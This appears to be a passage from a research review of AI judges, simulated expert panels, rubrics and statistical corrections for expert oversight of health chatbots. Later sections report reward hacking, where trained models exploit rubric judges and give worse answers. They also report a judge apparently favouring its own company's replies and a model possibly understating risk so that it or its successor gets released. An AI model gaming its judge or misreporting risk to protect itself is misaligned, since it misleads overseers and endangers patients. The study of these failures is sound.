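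In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine judges from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same model.

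| Source of the votes | Error correlation | Independent opinions in five votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, Fermi problems (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| One model (*Multi-agent Scaling*) | 0.53–0.97 | 1.0–1.6 |
| Different models, Fermi problems (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Different models, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.0 |

Human experts aren't independent either, since a hard question is hard for everyone. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the study defined the correct answer as whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so an error shared by most of them would have counted as correct. The real gap between human and simulated panels may therefore be smaller.

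When votes depend on one another, unanimity is weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9% of those. If their votes had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

None of these studies varied the persona, and Kohli suggests that personas could in principle reduce the correlation. Two results from Fortuna and Bertalanič make a large reduction seem unlikely. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, more than quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the panel's error by only about 1%, which suggests that varied answers can still share the same mistake. Giving each panel member a different method to break down the problem reduced the error by 4.6%, which was not significant after correction for the number of methods tested.

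Feedback doesn't remove shared mistakes either. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their shared error didn't change. This is a reason to distrust the near-agreement Lorenz and Fritz's personas reached after feedback. Lorenz and Fritz instead recommend using disagreement before feedback and disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty.

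### Would a mixture of models do better?

Different models disagree more than different personas do, which is a reason to build panels from several models. Doing so helps a little. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for panels that each used just one of them. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a panel using only the most accurate model.

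Larger panels have the same problem, so adding judges does not necessarily make the verdicts more valid. Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 77.7% of items in one dataset, while its best judge alone was right on 84.2%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

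Using the best model alone requires knowing which model is best, and finding that out requires questions with trustworthy answers. Without such questions, a mixture at least protects against choosing a bad model. Newer models may not solve the problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite two 2025 studies, by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, as evidence that errors correlate more strongly among more capable models.

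### Simulated panels in AI safety

In the cyber risk study, Murray and colleagues compared five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their nine human experts. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Lorenz and Fritz used similar personas and the same scenario, but their Opus 4.1 panel put the number of attackers at almost six times the human figure. The prompts also differed, but it seems that the direction of a simulated panel's error can depend on the model.

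These errors multiply, because the total risk is the product of the separate estimates. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each 50% too low, the total is an eighth of what it should be. In Murray and colleagues' study, the human panel sometimes estimated an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated panel did. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, although they were told in the prompt that it could do everything the weaker one could. One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and consider the models more useful for finding where experts disagree and which defences to prioritize.

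Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, proposed using simulated experts to estimate how likely objections to a safety case are to hold. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. They ran 50 simulated experts on GPT-4o mini, with roles such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The panel's estimates were 67% that developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting down a dangerous system, and 19% that a model would scheme to get around the training used to test it.

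The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found it better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing well between likely and unlikely events, and the simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans did.

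When Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times on each objection, the results typically varied by 4 to 7 points. They consider this consistency a strength of the method, but it shows only that the same model gives similar answers when asked again. The results are also far less precise than a safety case needs. Barrett and colleagues calculate that an argument with seven parts needs 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If confidence in each part were five points lower, overall confidence would be about 66%.

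*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed whether simulated experts should have any role in AI risk assessment. Some participants were concerned about the lack of validation, but there was also a strong desire to find out whether the method works, because so few people understand both AI and the relevant risks. The report lists comparing different models as a primary research question and comparing prompts as a secondary one, an order that Lorenz and Fritz's results support.

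Jackson and colleagues favour combining simulated estimates with human oversight, partly because policymakers may trust human experts more even when a model forecasts equally well. They also warn of circularity. If a model underestimates how much its own abilities would help an attacker, it will report a low risk for systems like itself, and will do so under all five expert personas. A more capable model might also recognize that its estimate will affect whether a company is allowed to release it or its successor, which would give it a reason to report a low risk.

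## Where does a small amount of expert time do the most good?

Adding simulated experts to a panel doesn't supply knowledge that the underlying model lacks, so some of that knowledge has to come from people. A dietitian can write rubric criteria or a reference answer, score some answers for the judge to learn from, or check the judge's verdicts afterwards. A judge can use the same rubric to grade every chatbot's answer to the breakfast question, while a score covers only one answer unless it is added to a prompt or a training set. When the questions are known in advance, the evidence is strongest for having experts write the criteria.

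### Who should write the rubric?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge the same and changed only the rubric. Each judge had to pick the better answer in 1,147 pairs covering chat, coding, science, safety and instruction-following. It did this with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with one that people had written without seeing the answers.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
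| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 39% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 60% | 83% |

Guessing would score 50%. The judges did so badly without a rubric because the researchers favoured hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap between the last two columns would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. The human rubrics also took more work, since two annotators wrote criteria independently and a senior reviewer merged them. But two human criteria, picked at random, brought Gemini 3 Flash to 75%, while a full rubric it wrote itself brought it to 58%. Generating up to 32 machine-written rubrics per question barely changed the result.

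One of the questions was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which leaves out the interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking for the rate. The model-written rubric covered the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. On the 80 or so safety pairs, judges were right 25% to 39% of the time with model-written rubrics and 89% to 95% of the time with human rubrics, which specified when an answer should be a refusal.

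These were general tasks, and the gap can be much smaller in specialist work. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, two clinicians and OpenAI's o3 each wrote a rubric for each of 823 medical appointments. A judge then used each rubric to rank ten notes that an AI documentation tool had produced from the appointment. With the first four versions of the tool, the rankings based on the two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with those based on o3's. With the last three, Kendall's tau was 0.38 to 0.43 between the two clinicians' rankings and 0.42 to 0.46 between the clinicians' rankings and o3's.

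Part of the reason is that the notes got better. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and when ten notes are all nearly perfect, their order depends on trivial differences. The task also suits a model. A good note records what happened in the appointment, and o3 had the transcript, so it needed less unstated knowledge than a dietitian uses to notice a missing insulin warning. (Several of the authors, including the lead author, work for the company that makes the tool.)

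The clinicians' rubrics also had to pass a test. Before writing a rubric, the clinician picked the best and worst of several notes. The rubric passed only if the judge, using it, scored the best note above the worst in every combination of three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Evidently, an expert can write a sensible-looking rubric that doesn't lead a judge to reproduce the expert's preference. The test detects such rubrics and requires only two extra judgments from the expert.

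### Drafts for experts to correct

Experts could save time by editing a rubric that a model has drafted. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic system for writing these drafts. The system generates five rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, then adds and removes criteria. In one step, a model writes a deliberately bad answer whose faults the rubric might miss, and a second model lists those faults, which become new criteria.

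Tkachenko and colleagues compared how the system's finished rubrics and expert-written ones ranked eight answers to each question. The average correlation was 0.52 in law and finance, where the system also had an expert's reasoning to work from, and 0.39 in health. Those figures are modest, but hard to interpret without knowing how well two experts' rubrics would agree on the same answers. In the clinical notes study, agreement between two clinicians' rubrics was far from perfect. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the drafts.

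A dietitian who starts from a draft may miss whatever the draft leaves out. She could guard against this by first listing the two or three things she would check in any answer to the question, then comparing her list with the draft. If her list includes insulin and the draft doesn't, she has found in a few minutes an omission she might otherwise have missed.

A deployed chatbot receives questions that nobody has written a rubric for. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested a way to reuse physicians' rubrics for new questions. They told Qwen3-14B that it was "a physician-annotator" and asked it to write rubrics for health questions. Even with this persona, its rubrics matched the physicians' poorly. The match improved when the prompt also included rubrics that physicians had written for similar questions. For example, a rubric about skipping breakfast on insulin could help with a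 later question about fasting for Ramadan.

Once experts have written the criteria, a model can often apply them about as consistently as another expert would. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of law and finance tasks, two experts and several model judges marked whether answers met each expert-written criterion. The best two judges agreed with the experts at an average kappa of 0.60, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.59.

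Judges still misapply good rubrics. In one coding task studied by Zhang and colleagues, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, then chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. A developer can prevent this error by having the judge mark each criterion separately and using a program to work out the verdict, automatically failing any answer that misses an essential criterion.

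### Reference answers and expert instructions

A reference answer is most useful when a question has one right answer, as in the maths problems that Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4. It helps less with open questions because one good answer rarely contains everything an expert would look for. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the physician-written answers in HealthBench did not score highly on the benchmark's physician-written rubrics. A judge that treated such an answer as complete could overlook the same omissions in the responses it grades.

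Experts can also explain how to compare an answer with its reference. Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, tested this on daily reports from oil and gas drilling, which a model had written from sensor data. Judges scored how closely each generated sentence matched a reference sentence, in three ways:

- **A simple prompt** asked for one overall score.
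- **A weighted prompt** gave eight criteria based on the work of expert annotators. Half the weight went to whether the main drilling operation was right, and the judge worked out the total itself.
- **The third version** used the same criteria, but a program added up the scores.

Instructions drawn from experts substantially outperformed the minimal prompt in large models, and the advantage grew with model size. Small models often missed errors in numbers and technical terms even with the detailed instructions. In one example, the reference describes a 12¼-inch drilling assembly going down to 6,401 feet, but the generated sentence gives a 12½-inch hole and 6,350 feet. A judge that misses such differences will apply the experts' weights to the wrong scores. Benzine and colleagues found that the structured prompts amplified small models' errors.

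Both structured prompts began by telling the judge that it knew drilling well and was an "impartial, expert judge". The study didn't test those words separately from the criteria. Benzine and colleagues caution against using general-purpose judges as drop-in replacements for experts.

### Training a judge on expert scores

Fine-tuning lets a judge learn from scores that physicians may find hard to explain in words. Buckley and colleagues' judge, PrecepTron, began as Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The training data came from 2 to 46 cases per task. The agreement rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on all five tasks, though kappa fell on one (weighted kappa in brackets):

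| Task | Before training | After training | Physicians with one another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult published cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Patient management | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

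The physicians did more scoring than the number of cases suggests, because each case had many answers. The two diagnostic reasoning cases supplied 93 scored responses. The two patient management cases probably supplied about 1,100 scores on individual questions, judging by the 1,715 from the three cases left for testing. The judge was tested on those three cases and four diagnostic reasoning cases, which is a narrow basis for predicting how it would handle new ones.

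Putting physicians' scores in the prompt was less reliable than training on them. Five scored examples improved agreement on some tasks but lowered it from 76% to 67% on consultation notes. GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the version that best matches the physicians' scores, lowered agreement on patient management from 72% to 63%. It had only two training cases, one for developing prompts and one for choosing between them, so it may have found a prompt that suited a single case.

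Buckley and colleagues compared these methods only on Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model might make better use of examples. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives its judge a prompt with expert-scored examples and a rubric of 15 to 40 points per task. Anyone who puts scored examples in a judge's prompt should hold back some other scored answers to check that the examples help.

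A judge fine-tuned on a panel's scores also learns the panel's habits. In one test, GPT-5 saw only the opening words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart, and suggested an overactive thyroid and two heart-rhythm disorders. The correct diagnosis was an abnormal passage between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, caused by an earlier procedure. PrecepTron still gave GPT-5 the top mark, which is meant for lists that include the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment that may reflect lenient grading by the physicians whose scores trained the judge. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies, but because it had learned from the original panels' scores, this doesn't show the panels were right.

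A fine-tuned judge's training may also go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, examine how such judges handle answers from newer models and unfamiliar questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, tests its physician-trained judge on answers from 11 models absent from the training data, and uses GPT-5.1 as its main judge partly to avoid depending on a specialized one.

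For a new task, Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 answers from weak and strong models, and from people where relevant, with at least two physicians scoring each. The range of quality matters because a judge trained only on good answers learns little about bad ones. It makes sense to use the scores to test an existing judge before training one, since the existing judge may already be good enough.

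### Correcting the judge's average

Experts can also correct a judge's results without changing the judge. Suppose it passes 80% of 10,000 answers from a chatbot. Experts check another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same source. The judge passes 80% of those too, but the experts pass only 70%. The judge is 10 points too generous on the answers the experts saw, so the correction subtracts 10 points from its overall result:

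corrected rate = judge's rate on the 10,000 + (experts' rate on the 200 − judge's rate on the 200)

= 80% + (70% − 80%) = 70%

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It makes the estimate more precise because the judge's verdicts on the 10,000 answers help to show whether the sample of 200 is typical. Here the corrected estimate is the same as the experts' own 70%. But if the 200 answers had been unusually good by chance, with the judge passing 84% of them and the experts 73%, the correction would have given 80% + (73% − 84%) = 69%.

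To calculate how much more precise, let J be the judge's verdict on an answer and E the experts', each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With N answers that only the judge has seen and n that the experts have checked too, the variance is:

variance = Var(J) / N + Var(J − E) / n

The first term is tiny when N is large. The second is small when the judge makes few errors or makes the same error consistently. Suppose that among the 200 answers, the judge passed 24 that the experts failed and failed 4 that the experts passed. Then Var(J − E) = 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13, and the variance is 0.16/10,000 + 0.13/200 = 0.00067. The experts' labels alone would give a variance of 0.70 × 0.30/200 = 0.00105.

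A tuned version does slightly better by giving the judge less influence:

corrected rate = experts' rate on the 200 + λ × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 200)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. The best value here is about 0.74. An older alternative, the Rogan–Gladen method, works backwards from the share of good answers the judge passes and the share of bad ones it fails. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that it is less precise than the sampling correction in large samples. Their formulas give these margins of error for the example:

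| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 80% | ±0.8 points |
| Experts alone | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70% | ±7.5 points |
| Sampling correction | 70% | ±5.1 points |
| Tuned correction | 70% | ±4.8 points |

Using the judge alone gives the most precise estimate, but it is also the only estimate that is wrong. With the tuned correction, the 200 expert labels give about as much precision as 345 would without the judge, which is useful but far from enough to replace the experts.

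Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the gain can't be much larger in the cases where people most want it. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', no unbiased method can multiply the value of randomly chosen expert labels by more than:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the chatbot is right. The multiplier is then at most 2, however many answers the judge grades.

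For example, suppose experts pass 90% of a better chatbot's answers, and the judge agrees with the experts on 86%. In 200 answers, 20 are bad and the judge makes 28 errors. Even if it catches all 20 bad answers, it must also fail 28 good ones, so most of the answers it fails are good. With the judge's help, the 200 expert labels would then be worth at most about 309.

In practice, the gains were usually smaller than the limit. When Dorner and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, apart from one case where letting the judge express degrees of certainty raised it slightly above 2. The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering, or if there is enough data to train a specialized judge that makes fewer errors than the chatbot. Checking whether an answer mentions insulin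 is easier than knowing that it should, so an expert-written rubric may also make the correction more effective.

The correction has to be repeated for every chatbot because a judge can overrate one and underrate another. Checking 200 answers from each of ten chatbots, or 2,000 in total, would take one expert about 400 hours at the pace of the Swiss law experts, who spent about ten hours on 50 answers.

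### Which answers should experts read?

Correcting the average doesn't correct individual verdicts. In the first example, about 3,000 of the 10,000 answers are bad and the judge passes 1,200 of them. If the answers go to patients, the hospital needs to find those 1,200 among the 8,000 that passed.

An obvious method is to send experts the answers on which the judge's confidence is lowest. Developers can measure confidence by having the judge give a score or by checking whether it repeats the same verdict over several runs. Suppose experts have time to read 1,000 of the passed answers. A random 1,000 would contain about 150 bad ones. If the judge's confidence is a useful guide, the 1,000 passes with the lowest confidence might contain 300, but that would leave 900 bad answers among the 7,000 higher-confidence passes that no expert would read.

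Some of the most dangerous errors may be in that group. A judge that has never connected insulin with missed meals is unlikely to flag an answer that ignores the connection. Earlier results add to this concern. The two judges that agreed best with physicians on MedQADE never abstained, and Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimously wrong.

Dorner and colleagues point out that using a judge's confidence to choose which verdicts experts check can also distort comparisons between chatbots. Suppose a judge is often unsure about chatbot A's plain answers but confident about chatbot B's polished ones. Experts will then correct many verdicts on A and few on B. If the judge was too generous to both, B will come out ahead because more of its inflated verdicts went uncorrected.

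Experts can instead choose topics where an error would do the most harm, such as insulin, pregnancy or drug doses, and read more of those answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for judges that are more accurate in some parts of a dataset than in others by estimating their errors separately in each part. For example, suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers concern risky medicines. A random sample of 200 would include only about 20 of them, so the hospital has experts check 100 from that group and 100 from the rest. They pass 52% of the first group and 72% of the second. The overall rate must reflect the real size of each group:

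0.10 × 52% + 0.90 × 72% = 70%

Counting all 200 checks equally would give 62% and make the chatbot look worse than it is. The hospital also learns that nearly half of the answers about risky medicines are bad, which the overall figure of 70% doesn't show.

The hospital can test whatever rule it uses on answers that experts have already labelled. If the tenth of answers the rule selects contains only about a tenth of the judge's errors, the rule is no better than chance. The experts should also read a random sample of the answers the rule doesn't select. In the example above, about 13 of every 100 confident passes were bad, so even a sample of 100 would almost certainly expose the problem.

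## Is it safe to let a simulated expert oversee an AI system?

A judge can be accurate enough to score a benchmark and still be unsafe as an overseer. Suppose a health chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. A model judge with a dietitian persona checks them all. It misses 40% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

harmful answers missed = 0.40 × 200 = 80

good answers flagged = 0.01 × 9,800 = 98

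agreement with experts = (10,000 − 80 − 98) / 10,000 = 98.2%

This would be an excellent result on a benchmark. The judge flags 120 harmful answers and 98 good ones, so it estimates the rate of harm at 2.2%, when the true rate is 2%. The harmful answers it misses and the good ones it flags nearly cancel out in the average, but 80 patients still receive harmful advice.

Agreement can even favour the more dangerous of two judges. Compare this judge with one that passes everything and with a stricter one that misses only 5% of the harmful answers but flags 5% of the good ones:

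| Judge | Harmful answers missed (of 200) | Good answers flagged (of 9,800) | Agreement rate | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes everything | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Judge in the example | 80 | 98 | 98.2% | 0.57 |
| Stricter judge | 10 | 490 | 95.0% | 0.41 |

The stricter judge lets through an eighth as many harmful answers as the judge in the example, but it scores worse on both measures. Neither measure gives more weight to a missed warning about insulin than to a false alarm, although the missed warning does more damage.

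Rare errors are also hard to measure. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about four harmful ones, and a judge that misses 40% of them would still have a 13% chance of catching all four. Experts would have to label about 5,000 answers to find 100 harmful ones.

### When the patient leaves something out

A chatbot can give harmful advice when a patient leaves out something important. If the man who wants to skip breakfast doesn't say that he takes insulin, a careful dietitian will ask about his medication. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, a July 2026 study, tested whether judges notice when a chatbot fails to do this. It deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models reply. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. A reply passed if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question.

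Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One passed 52% and the other 70%. The table compares the judges with the stricter clinician, first individually and then as a panel:

| Judge or panel rule | Replies passed | Passed by the judge, failed by the clinician | Kappa with the clinician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 17 | 0.26 |
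| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 16 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 9 | 0.55 |
| At least two judges pass it | 82% | 16 | 0.30 |
| At least three pass it | 70% | 12 | 0.39 |
| All four pass it | 62% | 8 | 0.56 |

All four judges were more permissive than this clinician, and nearly all their errors were passing replies that the clinician failed. The best panel rule, which passed a reply only if all four judges did, did no better than Grok alone. It probably did better than the other two rules because it made a lenient panel stricter, not because combining four models added knowledge. The judges also shared errors, as simulated panels do. Of the 31 replies that all four judges passed, the stricter clinician failed 8 and the more lenient clinician failed 5.

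The kappas are too imprecise to rank the judges or the rules because they come from only 50 replies. The two clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), and GPT-5.5 was the only judge clearly more permissive than the more lenient clinician. The study suggests that the clinicians may follow different but defensible policies. One might want the chatbot to ask for missing facts before advising, while the other might accept safety advice that depends on those facts. A hospital would have to choose a policy before it could call a judge too lenient.

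The deletions were crude. Most of the shortened messages in the clinicians' sample broke off mid-word, and some questions were still answerable. However, the gap between the judges and the human majority was wider on the 28 replies to clinical questions where information was actually missing, at 29 percentage points instead of 21. The study's sole author, a physician whose company funded it, decided which replies belonged in that group and was one of the three raters whose judgments determined the majority. The comparisons with the two independent clinicians don't depend on the author's labels.

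The study also found signs that judges favour models from their own company. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, the second-lowest rate of the four models. The three judges from other companies put the figure at 30%, close to the highest. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. The remaining advantage of about 10 percentage points could be chance if GPT-5.5 is taken alone. Across all four companies, the effect had a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible in a test that compared only 24 possible ways to pair judges with models.

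The study used only one model per company, so its results can't show whether a judge favours its own company or a familiar style. Either bias would be a reason not to make GPT-5.5 the sole overseer of a chatbot built on GPT-5.5. Giving the judge a dietitian persona wouldn't make it independent, because it would still have the same weights as the chatbot.

### Training a model against its judge

A judge's error rate can also change once a model learns from its verdicts, because the model may produce more and more of the answers that the judge overrates.

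In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues used judges' scores as a training reward. The scores rose, but expert annotators' ratings of the outputs changed by only 0.02. Accuracy was 45.9% without the training and 44.2% with it. The researchers attribute the higher scores to better structure and presentation.

Training can also make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to answer health questions from a judge's rubric scores. The researchers then tested it against the kind of rubric used in training and against separate criteria that physicians had agreed on:

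| Model | Score on the training type of rubric | Score on the physicians' criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After ordinary rubric training | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training with grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets of criteria, so these results aren't clinicians' verdicts. But two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

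The researchers trace much of the problem to adding up points. Suppose the earlier breakfast rubric (five points for the insulin warning, two for the diabetes team and one for plain language) also gives one point for each of five general health tips. These two answers earn the same score:

with the warning but no tips: 5 + 2 + 1 = 8

with all five tips but no warning: 2 + 1 + 5 = 8

The tips are easier to learn than the clinical reasoning, so training favours them. Before any training, the researchers confirmed this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

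Their remedy groups related criteria and gives a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the warning and the diabetes team form one group worth seven points, the answer without the warning drops to 6 while the other stays at 8. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. The remedy recovered part of the loss, but the trained model still scored far below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria.

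A better judge also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compares models trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers examined the criteria on which the judge had started giving the model credit. The share of this new credit that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

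The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement. Even after training with the stronger judge, frontier models judging without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers overall. So a stronger judge makes fewer errors for the model to exploit, but it can't make up for what the rubric leaves out.

Combining judges does not remove the errors they share, either. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that models learn a judge's systematic errors more readily than its random ones, and that training with a jury of judges still passes on doubts they share. If the judges rate a certain kind of correct answer as doubtful, the trained model may refuse to give such answers even when it is able to.

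Developers can be misled in much the same way even when no model is being trained, if they choose a design because model judges prefer it. In *WHO PREFERS STRUCTURED REASONING?*, Claude Opus 4.6 judges scored a multi-step method of analysing documents 16% to 32% higher than a single prompt. Judges from two other model families also preferred the multi-step method. Four domain experts, who didn't know which method had produced which analysis, were divided.

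Clinicians do sometimes confirm the gains. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a model trained in simulated clinics improved significantly on 8 of 10 automated measures. Clinicians then compared its work with the original model's on 97 cases, again without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained model's in 87.6% of them. This comparison was necessary because the automated scores also rose in the unsuccessful experiments.

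A developer should therefore measure a judge's agreement with experts again after training, using the trained model's own answers. The developer also shouldn't use the judge that supplied the reward to monitor the finished chatbot. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek marked as failing. It did so on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half afterwards.

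### How to test an overseer that isn't an expert

Sandwiching tests whether a non-expert can supervise a capable model. The model sits between the non-expert, who can't reliably check its work, and an expert, who can. The non-expert supervises the model using the method being tested, and the expert judges the result only at the end. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Cotra proposed the technique in 2021, Irving and Askell had anticipated it in 2019, and Bowman and colleagues tested it in 2022.

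In a recent example, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (February 2026), a user without enough software experience to specify or check a program works with a model to write the program's requirements. An expert who took no part then assesses how well the requirements capture what the user wanted. The aim is for the non-expert's supervision to produce a result close to what an expert's would.

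In a test of an expert persona, the judge would take the non-expert's place. Researchers could train three copies of a health chatbot, one with feedback from a plain judge, one with feedback from the same judge told that it is a dietitian, and one with feedback from real dietitians. A separate group of dietitians would then grade all three without knowing which was which. Suppose they approve 70% of the first chatbot's answers, 72% of the second's and 90% of the third's:

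share of the gap closed by the persona = (72 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 10%

This would measure how the persona affects the finished chatbot, including any harm from training against the judge's errors. The researchers can't learn this from an agreement rate measured beforehand. They should also compare the number of harmful answers, because a chatbot with a higher approval rate could still give dangerous advice more often.

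Sandwiching requires experts whose verdicts can be trusted. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that AI safety research may not have them. Many oversight methods divide a hard question into easier parts, but some parts still require judgment, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether the next AI agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about that, and a mistake could invalidate any safety argument that relies on the experiment. According to the paper, dividing the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

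### Does the word "expert" make people trust a verdict too much?

A dietitian's title is a sign of training and supervised practice, but a developer can give a model the same title by typing a few words. If a nurse sees "approved by our AI dietitian", the label might discourage her from checking the answer herself.

There is little direct evidence on whether expert personas have this effect on people. *The Silent Judge* found that GPT-4o favoured answers labelled "Expert", but that result is about a model's trust, not a person's. Fluent writing can mislead people too, as when the Polish examiners at first thought the models' judgments looked legally valid. But the expert annotators in Alazraki and colleagues' study gave almost no extra credit for the presentation that had raised the model judges' scores.

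Researchers could test the label's effect directly with a simple experiment in which nurses see a set of verdicts that includes some wrong approvals, with the source labeled "automated check" for half the nurses and "AI dietitian" for the rest. If the second group accepted more of the wrong approvals, the label would be the cause. Until someone runs this test, a developer could keep the persona in the prompt, leave it out of what users see, and show users how often the judge misses harmful answers.

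### What the EU requires of human overseers

*Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A model judge isn't a natural person, so it can't fill this role, whatever its persona.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

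Neither article specifies a profession or qualification, so they don't explicitly require a doctor to oversee a medical system. They also don't prohibit a human overseer from using a model judge to decide what to read first. But an overseer who can't tell when the judge is wrong would hardly have the necessary competence.

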